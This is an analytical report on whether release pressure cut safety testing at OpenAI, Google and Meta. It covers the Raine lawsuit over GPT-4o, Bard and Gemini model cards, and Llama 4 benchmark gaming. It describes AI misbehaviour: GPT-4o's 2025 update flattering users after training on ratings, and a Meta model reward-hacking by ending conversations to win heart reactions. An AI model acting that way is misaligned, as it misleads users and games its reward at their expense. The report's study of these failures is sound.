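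For models released in 2026, the system cards and launch dates give only rough limits on testing time. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. That is much longer than the week for GPT-4o, but Astra's results had alarmed the company, so its schedule may not be typical. For Fable 5.1, the period was three months or less and included training as well as tests. Neither figure shows how long testers had with the final model.

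### The claim in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that Altman moved up the deadline for GPT-4o to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI did "a week of testing instead of months of testing".

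The family's lawyers give more detail of the allegation in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. They allege that Altman learned in the spring of 2024 that Google would present its new model on 14 May, brought forward a launch planned for later in the year, and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The Raines make these claims on "information and belief", a legal phrase meaning they think the claims are true but have no first-hand knowledge. For the shortened tests, the lawyers refer to "reports" and repeat quotations that first appeared in the Post. The lawsuit is therefore not a second source for the one-week claim, so the claim's grade is unchanged.

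The lawyers go further than the press in places. They describe months of planned tests and a launch originally meant for later in the year, which neither the Post nor Fortune mentioned. They say Altman refused to move the date, while Fortune's source named Murati, who may have been passing on Altman's decision. They also attribute "We basically failed at the process" to an OpenAI employee. The word "we" makes that likely, but the Post described the speaker only as a person familiar with the matter. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a June 2026 lawsuit, contains much the same version and should not count as further confirmation.

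The link from the short test period to Adam's death is the weakest part of the argument. The week that the Post described was for tests of catastrophic risks, and more time for those would probably not have shown how ChatGPT treats a distressed teenager over several months. The model had also changed since its launch. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, and by the following April OpenAI had probably updated GPT-4o several times. (The update that the company withdrew for flattering users came out later that month, after his death.)

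The lawyers have better evidence that OpenAI used the wrong kind of test. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, its system card included new results for GPT-4o. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had a perfect score when testers asked a single question, but scored 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before launch. If they are right, six more weeks of the same testing would still have produced a perfect score, and extra time would have helped only if testers had used it to design a more realistic test.

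On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That wording suggests that the tests in 2024 missed the problem, but it doesn't show whether this was because testers lacked time or because nobody had thought to look for it.

The lawyers also blame the rush for contradictions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced older guidance that the lawyers read as requiring the model to refuse any discussion of self-harm. OpenAI now instructed the model to offer support, and not to end the conversation or encourage self-harm. But elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers say OpenAI made the change intentionally to keep users engaged. A company could make that choice without a deadline, so proving it would strengthen the family's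 case against OpenAI but wouldn't show that release pressure caused the harm.

Internal emails and sworn testimony could settle who set the launch date and why. Elon Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of putting profit ahead of safety, but on 18 May 2026 the jury found only that he had sued too late. The Lines complaint quotes Sutskever and Murati accusing Altman of dishonesty, which affects how far to trust his word but doesn't show how many days the testers had.

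The Raine case is still at an early stage. On 3 February 2026 a judge in San Francisco grouped it with 11 other cases against OpenAI and paused them until a single judge could take charge, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI had supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine had opposed it. In late July a judge began planning how to handle the cases, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By then there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The litigation could last for years. The fallback plan from April 2024 and the test logs from that May would be the most useful documents for assessing release pressure.

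## Google: from Bard in 2023 to Gemini 4 in 2026

OpenAI reportedly rushed GPT-4o in 2024 to get ahead of Google, which had earlier hurried to catch up with OpenAI. Google had no consumer chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December its leaders had declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023.

### Bard: known faults and a disputed risk evaluation

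Bloomberg described the launch a month later, in an article that also appeared in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Its reporters spoke to 18 current and former workers and saw internal documents. Google had asked employees to try Bard shortly before the launch, and one called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and there was a similar complaint about its advice on scuba diving. In February an employee had written in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

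These objections count as a documented claim, because Bloomberg saw screenshots of the discussion. Google launched Bard even though its employees had already found serious faults, whereas GPT-4o's testers complained that they had too little time.

The most serious claim is about Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google. People familiar with the matter said that in March she overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who had concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and passed the result to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

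Gennai's reply confirms that the evaluation changed before it reached the people who decided, but not that she weakened it. Adding risks to a list would normally make it more alarming. However, she didn't say what happened to the reviewers' conclusion that Bard wasn't ready. The senior leaders either saw that conclusion and knowingly took a risk their reviewers had advised against, or decided without the most important finding. Comparing the reviewers' version with the one sent to the leaders would show whether she weakened the evaluation and whether the leaders were given that conclusion.

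The evidence that leaders wanted speed is better. Bloomberg quoted Gennai telling the reviewers in December that products still had to score 100% on child safety, but that for fairness "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough to launch. Workers also said that leaders had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the new AI tools. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought its checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than rival chatbots. Bloomberg did not report any case of Bard's advice harming someone.

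According to the workers, Google's leaders believed the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". Two years later, Google used a similar label to explain why a safety report was missing.

### Sergey Brin's memo

In February 2025 Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who had returned to work on AI, sent a memo to hundreds of employees at Google DeepMind, the company's AI division. The New York Times first reported the memo, and The Verge printed it in full in *Google’s co-founder tells AI staff to stop “building nanny products”*. Outsiders can therefore read what a leader asked for, which is rare.

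Fortune (2025) reported that Brin recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity". He criticised people who did the bare minimum, but warned that working more than 60 hours could lead to burnout. He wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot", meaning the race to build AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and that Google would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. In the passage most relevant to safety, quoted in PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*, he complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters" and said staff should trust users more.

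The memo is strong evidence of pressure to work faster, but weaker evidence of pressure to release models sooner, because the published accounts mention no launch date and no instruction to shorten tests. Brin's remark about filters is closer to evidence of pressure on training, in that he was asking for fewer restrictions on how the models behave. Whether that was reckless depends on whether he meant filters that block harmless questions or filters that block help with weapons. Running the same harmless and dangerous requests through Gemini models from before and after February 2025 would show whether the restrictions changed, but not whether Brin caused the change.

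Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, seems to have welcomed Brin's involvement. He said the founders' return had "been fantastic", according to Fortune (2026).

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, about a month after the memo. The model was probably nearly finished when Brin wrote, so the memo is unlikely to have affected it much. Google called it its most capable model yet and soon offered it free to hundreds of millions of users, but published no model card (Google's name for a system card). According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no card because the release was "experimental". The company said it had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model left the experimental stage.

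In April, Fortune (2025) reported on an apparent breach of commitments Google made to the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. In 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for significant new public releases. The "experimental" label matters because Google's report was late from the first day if an experimental version counts as a public release, but was not yet due if it does not.

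Google's reading would be reasonable for a trial with a few thousand volunteers, since a company learns from such trials and may change the model afterwards. It is much harder to defend for a model that anyone could use free of charge, because someone looking for help with a weapon gets the same help however the company labels the model.

Google's documents also suggest that the "experimental" label was flexible. Google published the first card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. According to a footnote in the May edition, the version previously identified as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", so the same model had carried both names. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the division's list of such documents, has no card for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google explains in a footnote that it released that model "as an experimental model only".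 Under that approach, a model could stay in public use indefinitely without a card.

The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". A fuller technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, twelve weeks after the release. Google said it would publish such a report "once per model family". Bankston worried that fine-tuned versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, might then get no separate results, even though they can behave quite differently from the original.

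In August, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. In an open letter published by PauseAI, they rejected the idea that a company can avoid its obligations by calling a public model experimental (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Their case is strong on the purpose of the commitments but less clear on the wording, which calls for public transparency without setting a deadline and allows exceptions for sensitive information. The 2023 promise seems a better basis for saying that Google broke its word.

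The late card is well documented and was a failure to inform the public, but none of this evidence shows that Google skipped tests. Google may, as it maintains, have finished every test before 25 March and been slow to write up the results, or it may have done some of the testing in the three weeks after the release. Dates beside each result would show which happened. Google does seem to have shared the model with one outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, only after the release.

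### Four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks

Google published the model card for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, more promptly. Its list of model cards gives the card's last update as 18 November 2025, the day the model came out, so the card was available by then.

Google released Gemini 4 in stages. On 30 September 2026 it gave the first version, Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). On 28 October Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been running Google DeepMind since August, announced a second model, Carbon, which also went first to selected cyber defenders (*Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). He then announced Carbon's general release on 10 November (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), Hydrogen on 12 November (*Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*) and Neon on 18 November (*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Artificial Analysis (2026) counted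 four models in "just seven weeks" in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

| Model | First outside access | General release | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as "experimental" | June 2025 | Mid-April 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | By 18 November 2025 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, cybersecurity partners | Probably mid-October 2026 | By 13 October 2026 |
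| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, cyber defenders | 10 November 2026 | Date not established |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 | Date not established |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 18 November 2026 | Date not established |

The last three dates are missing because this version of the list does not include those models. Its newest entry is from 5 November, when Carbon was available only to selected users and Hydrogen and Neon were not yet out. Google may well have published all three model cards on launch day.

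Google published much more about the safety of Argon than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of human control, with sections on independent testing. On 13 October Google also published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Carbon went through the US government's voluntary testing before release, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Google promised wider access "as soon as possible" but didn't name a date, which left it room to wait if the tests went badly.

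A company can test several models at once, so a fast release cadence is not itself evidence of skipped work. Suppose, with invented dates, that Google tested each model for six weeks before any outsider used it, starting Carbon on 16 September, Hydrogen on 1 October and Neon on 7 October. All three could have had the full six weeks, but Google would have been testing them simultaneously for three weeks in October. If a fast cadence did cause cuts, they would most likely be in expert red-teaming, which depends on people's time.

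Later models in a family may also need less new testing. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, one point above Carbon, so Google could reasonably expect the two models to have similar dangerous knowledge. Google would still need to run new tests of Neon's behaviour.

### What staff doubted about Gemini 4

Bloomberg reported on the day of Argon's launch that some employees were sceptical of it. The Star ran the story in English as *Google grapples with employee scepticism about new Gemini 4* (2026). 凤凰网's longer Chinese account, *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (2026), cites people with direct knowledge of the work who said that Argon did well on benchmarks but struggled with some real programming tasks. 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* reports that two people familiar with the model thought Google had concentrated too much on benchmark scores. All three articles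 rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so they don't corroborate each other.

Google called the criticism of Argon's programming inaccurate. An employee familiar with Argon's development, also speaking anonymously, said that the company had tested the models rigorously and that most colleagues considered Argon as good as the best rival models.

The sceptics complained about quality, and perhaps about tuning to benchmarks. Nobody in these accounts alleges that Google shortened its safety tests or that a leader refused a request for more time. Google had planned to release a model called Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but abandoned it because it missed internal targets. Its leaders were evidently willing to give up a launch when a model wasn't good enough, even with the company behind its rivals. But the reported targets seem to have concerned performance, so this is weak evidence of how they would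 respond to a poor safety result.

A lack of complaints from Google staff is only weakly reassuring, because employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that the company had restricted the internal forums where they used to voice doubts, and that speaking up had become futile.

### Records that would show skipped work

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out procedures for detecting dangerous abilities throughout a model's life. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, Google can deploy a model broadly only after an internal body approves a written argument that the model is safe enough (a "safety case"). If Google followed this rule, there should be a dated approval covering each of the four Gemini 4 models.

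An approval dated after a general release would be clear evidence of a breach. An approval from the day before would prove less, but it would be worth comparing with the test logs, which should identify the snapshot each team examined and when the team finished. If Neon's safety case relied on results from Carbon, the reviewers should have recorded why they expected the two models to behave alike. The most direct evidence of release pressure would be a message from an evaluator asking for more time, and the reply.

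## Meta's Llama 4 in 2025: an anonymous claim about training for benchmarks

In April 2025, an anonymous post in Chinese claimed that leaders at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had suggested training the company's Llama 4 models on benchmark questions so that the scores would look acceptable by an internal deadline. If true, this would be a case of pressure on training, whereas the complaints about GPT-4o and Bard were about launches.

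Meta had released two of the models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The company also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training. Expectations were high because DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had attracted enormous attention with an open-weight model of its own. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) cites a report by The Information that Meta had repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because it fell short of internal targets.

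### What the post said

The post appeared the day after the launch on 1point3acres, a forum for Chinese speakers in North America, and a translation soon reached Reddit. According to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, the poster claimed to be a researcher in Meta's generative AI organisation, but the claim was unverified and many Reddit users were sceptical.

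The author wrote that the model still lagged far behind the best open models after repeated training, so leaders had suggested mixing the test sets of various benchmarks into post-training to get presentable-looking results across all of them. The author said they found this unacceptable, had submitted their resignation, and had asked Meta to leave their name off the Llama 4 technical report.

The English translations differ in how serious they make the pressure sound. In the version in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, Meta might stop investing if the team missed a deadline at the end of April. The Reddit translation, quoted in FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad*, says only that failure "would lead to dire consequences". In Neowin's version, the author had also "heard" that a Meta vice-president who had recently resigned left for the same reason, while the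 Reddit version states this as fact.

That vice-president was presumably Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta and had announced her departure the week before. Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning, Deep Scandal* that he could not vouch for the rumour but that her exit seemed to corroborate it. Her exit is weak evidence, because Pineau worked in a different part of Meta from the Llama team, thanked her managers warmly when she announced she was leaving, and promoted Llama 4 on the weekend of its release, as VentureBeat pointed out. Her departure was also public before the post appeared, so an outsider could have added it to make an invented story more convincing.

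An outsider could also have known the other details that a reader could check. Users were already complaining about Llama 4's performance. The end of April was a natural deadline because Meta was holding LlamaCon, its first conference for Llama developers, on the 29th, and the conference was publicly known. This doesn't show that the author was lying, but nothing in the post demonstrates inside knowledge, and the claim remains untraced.

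### Who denied it

Within days, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, denied on X that the company had trained on test sets: "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He blamed the models' uneven quality on the services hosting them. He said Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready" and the hosts would need several days to get them working properly.

A second named person, closer to the work, also denied the claim. According to DataFunTalk's *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies*, a repost of a Chinese media report, Licheng Yu, an employee, replied in the comments that the team had not overfitted to test sets (trained the model to fit those particular questions). Yu reportedly led reinforcement learning on text and images for Llama 4, which was part of the stage where the post said the mixing was to happen.

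Both men had an interest in defending a model they had helped to build, but they flatly denied the claim under their own names, when a single leaked file could have proved them wrong. That makes it more likely that Meta did not deliberately train on test sets. It is weaker evidence about whether a manager ever proposed doing so. According to the post, leaders had "suggested" the mixing, and Al-Dahle denied that Meta had done it. Both statements would be true if a manager raised the idea and the team refused.

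There is better evidence that the launch itself was hurried. According to the LessWrong commentary *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a change in Meta's published code indicated that the company had moved the release from Monday to the Saturday before. When someone asked why Llama 4 had come out on a weekend, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied, "That's when it was ready." Two more days would hardly have affected the training, but they might have helped hosting services fix bugs.

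### Why training on test questions raises a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A model's score is useful only if it predicts how the model will do on similar questions it hasn't seen. When the test questions get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can recall some answers instead of working them out. Jikguard's *Meta's Llama 4 'herd' controversy and AI contamination, explained* compares this to a student who gets the answers before an exam.

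Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model can solve 60% of them without having seen the answers. If 200 of the questions and their answers are in its training data, it might get 190 of those right. It would still solve 60% of the other 800, or 480, for a total of 670 and a published score of 67%. But it would still score about 60% on 1,000 new questions of equal difficulty, because it is no better at the subject.

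Popular benchmarks are copied all over the web, and Meta trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. A company has to work hard to keep test questions out of that much text. This is partly why *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, although scathing about the models, treats the accusation of deliberate cheating as probably false. But mixing test sets into post-training on the scale the post described would be hard to do by accident, since that stage uses much less data and people choose it more carefully.

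### How outsiders can check

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reports that researchers did this for the first Llama model and found more than half of the test samples from some important benchmarks in its pretraining data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* notes that Meta has not named the public datasets it used for Llama 4, so outsiders cannot repeat the search. The post's claim was about post-training data, so even a full list of pretraining sources wouldn't settle it.

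Without the data, researchers can still test the model by writing new questions of the same difficulty, or changing the names and numbers in the old ones, and seeing whether the score falls. They need plenty of questions to do this. In the invented example, a drop from 67% to 60% would be convincing on 1,000 new questions but could easily be luck on 100. Because Llama 4 is open-weight, anyone can also give it the first half of a test question and see whether it completes it word for word.

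Critics of Llama 4 mostly made a rougher comparison, between the benchmarks Meta had chosen to publish and other tests. Maverick solved 16% of the 225 programming tasks in aider polyglot, well below older models of similar size. It scored 4.38% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On other independent tests it was in the middle of the field. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, confirmed Meta's scores on the benchmarks Meta had selected.

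One would expect this pattern if Meta had trained on its chosen benchmarks, but also if it had simply published the tests on which Maverick did best, or if the critics had used badly configured copies. Confirming the scores doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because a model trained on the benchmarks gets the same high score whoever runs the test. Comparing Maverick's scores on Meta's chosen benchmarks with its scores on freshly written versions of them would be much more informative than the aider result.

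### Two versions of Maverick

It is documented that Meta advertised a score from a model the public could not use. Maverick had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. That put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the version on the site, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the version available for download.

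Meta had disclosed this, though not prominently. Al-Dahle's launch statement, reproduced in *Llama 4* by the independent researcher Simon Willison, attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", which small print in Meta's materials described as "optimized for conversationality". Willison told The Verge that he regretted not reading the small print and that the score was "completely worthless" to him because he could not use the model that had received it.

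Two days after the launch, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests, added the downloadable version of the model to the site and changed its policies. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that LMArena's maintainers also apologised.

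In the published contests, the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, used more formatting and often included emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). These traits may explain why it had won so many votes. By 11 April the downloadable version was in 32nd place on the leaderboard, below rivals that had been available for months, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who had scrolled down to find it.

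A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, did not dispute any of this and said that "we experiment with all types of custom variants." The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the rules LMArena had at the time. Still, a developer who chose the model for its second-place rank would have downloaded a version that ranked 32nd.

The episode made the forum post more believable to many people, but it is evidence of a different practice. Meta tuned one version of Maverick to please LMArena's users and advertised the result. LMArena has no answer key to leak, because its users write their own questions and judge the answers themselves. Tuning to this benchmark shows that somebody at Meta cared a good deal about how the scores looked, but it doesn't show that anyone put test questions into the training data of the models the company released.

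### LeCun, Behemoth and the reorganisation

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" (quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*). Some readers took his on-the-record claim as confirmation of the anonymous 2025 post.

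The practice LeCun described is narrower than the word "fudged" implies. Using different models for different benchmarks means picking the version that does best on each test and presenting the scores as if they all came from one model. The LMArena entry was an example, and LeCun's remark suggests that there were others. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions for benchmarks, so the claim that it used different versions is now well supported. But a team can do this without training any version on test questions, and LeCun did not say in the quoted remarks that Meta's team had trained on them.

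LeCun also said that Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". If so, Zuckerberg probably had not ordered the selective reporting, though lower-level leaders could have. LeCun had reasons to be critical, since he was leaving to found a start-up and described his new boss, Alexandr Wang, as inexperienced. Those reasons seem to have little to do with his account of the benchmarks, and that account embarrassed a company where he had worked for more than a decade.

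What happened to Behemoth makes another of the post's claims more plausible, that Llama 4 models were missing internal targets in the spring. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that senior executives were "frustrated" by delays to the model, according to The Verge Today's *Meta splits its AI team to speed up rollouts*. Meta eventually abandoned it before release because it performed poorly, according to Lockwood's *Llama 4*. This fits less well with the idea that leaders would accept artificially good scores to meet a date, because they held back a model that they had already advertised as beating GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. They may have been more cautious by then because of the reaction to Maverick.

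Meta reorganised its AI staff later that May. It put Connor Hayes in charge of AI products, while Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel jointly led the unit that worked on Llama. Al-Dahle therefore kept a leading role for a time after the benchmark dispute. Larger changes followed when Meta invested about $15 billion in Wang's company, Scale AI, and chose Wang to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Small (2026) reported in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* that LeCun said Zuckerberg "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization".

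The reorganisation is decent evidence that Meta's leaders were unhappy with Llama 4's results, but almost no evidence about whether the team trained the model on test data. A company would have good reason to replace a team whether it had cheated or just built a weak model. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, explained his own dissatisfaction by the model's quality, calling Llama 4 a "disappointment" that lacked a clear focus and did not excel at anything in particular (Gairola, 2026, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'*).

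### A story about safety objections

The accusations above concern how good Llama 4 was. A February 2026 Intelligibberish story, *Meta Pushed Llama 4 Out the Door Over Safety Team Objections*, makes a more serious claim, that Meta released the model against the advice of its safety staff. According to the story, internal documents show that the staff had too little time for testing and got worrying results on dangerous abilities. Leaders supposedly refused their request for a delay.

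If this were true, it would matter more than a similar decision about ChatGPT, because Meta cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. But the article doesn't reproduce any document, name any employee or say when the warnings were given. It credits the documents to the news site Futurism, but no Futurism article appears to contain them.

It may be a garbled version of a real story. In late January 2026, a New Mexico court made public some internal Meta documents from a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that the documents indicate Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Futurism also covered that story, which came out shortly before the Llama 4 article. Both describe internal documents, worried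 safety staff and a leader who went ahead anyway. The connection is only a guess, and the Reuters story is about who could use a product, not how long Meta tested a model.

*Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* reports that the security company Virtue AI tested the released Llama 4 models and found "noticeable weaknesses" in their handling of everyday harms, along with refusals of harmless requests. Rushed safety work could have caused both faults, but so could unhurried work that was not very good. A dated request from Meta's safety staff for a delay would be far better evidence of rushing. If the story did come from the New Mexico case, the court exhibits would be the first place to look for such a request.

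## ChatGPT in 2025: training on user feedback and the "code red"

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o less than three weeks after Meta advertised a version of Llama 4 tuned to please voters on a leaderboard. OpenAI had trained the update partly on ratings from ChatGPT users. The updated model flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is untrue or bad for them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update.

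### How a new signal can outweigh an old one

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer by combining several reward signals. These include whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour after training depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight it gives each one.

For the April update, OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made flattery worse, but it has no evidence of a broad effect.

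OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, but Meta published them for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a Llama model to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, and set the weight on Love to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They called the version with a Love weight of 0.3 "Aggressive".

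Suppose a user asks those three versions about a weak business plan, and each can give a candid or a flattering answer. The weights below are Meta's, but the scores are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Love | Total, Love at 0 | Total, Love at 0.1 | Total, Love at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

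At a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer wins, although nobody reduced the weight on helpfulness. The order flips at 0.175, which is the candid answer's lead on the old signals (0.07) divided by the flattering answer's lead on Love (0.4). If the candid answer had led by only 0.02 on the old signals, any weight above 0.05 would have been enough. A new signal therefore has most influence where the old ones hardly distinguish between answers, and tone is probably one of those areas. (Adding up the scores of a single answer is a simplification, because Meta trained on each reward with a separate set of prompts.)

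Meta then tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the aggressive one, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so the aggressive version also learned to end conversations unnecessarily, a harmless example of reward hacking. In one case, it kept saying "Bye!" to someone who was typing gibberish.

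The two versions that Meta trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. OpenAI's testers, by contrast, said its update did too much to keep people talking. Both companies had rewarded answers that users liked, so the side effects of doing so seem hard to predict without testing.

### Why the tests missed the flattery

The April update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts and cover areas such as maths, coding and personality. But none of the tests that OpenAI required before launch measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

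The favourable A/B test, a trial with a small share of users, was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and how much they use the product. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on ratings or fixed prompts, and some of them found the model slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. The ratings and test results were good, and OpenAI gave them more weight than the testers' vague concern.

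OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, complaints and internal data had convinced staff that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation, which reduced the flattery quickly but only partly. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

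### The New York Times investigation

In November 2025 the New York Times published a more detailed account of the decision, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

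Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions of the update down to a handful. The one that did best with users was known internally as HH. Four employees said people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH "felt off". It validated users in over-the-top language and tried too hard to prolong conversations. After the release, one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model replied that the idea "has potential".

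Three employees said that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged the problem in hands-on testing. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right about when the discussion took place, the company had a more specific warning than its own account suggests.

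The investigation also describes the goals behind the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI had begun tracking how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial among staff. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, replied that OpenAI watches whether people return because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

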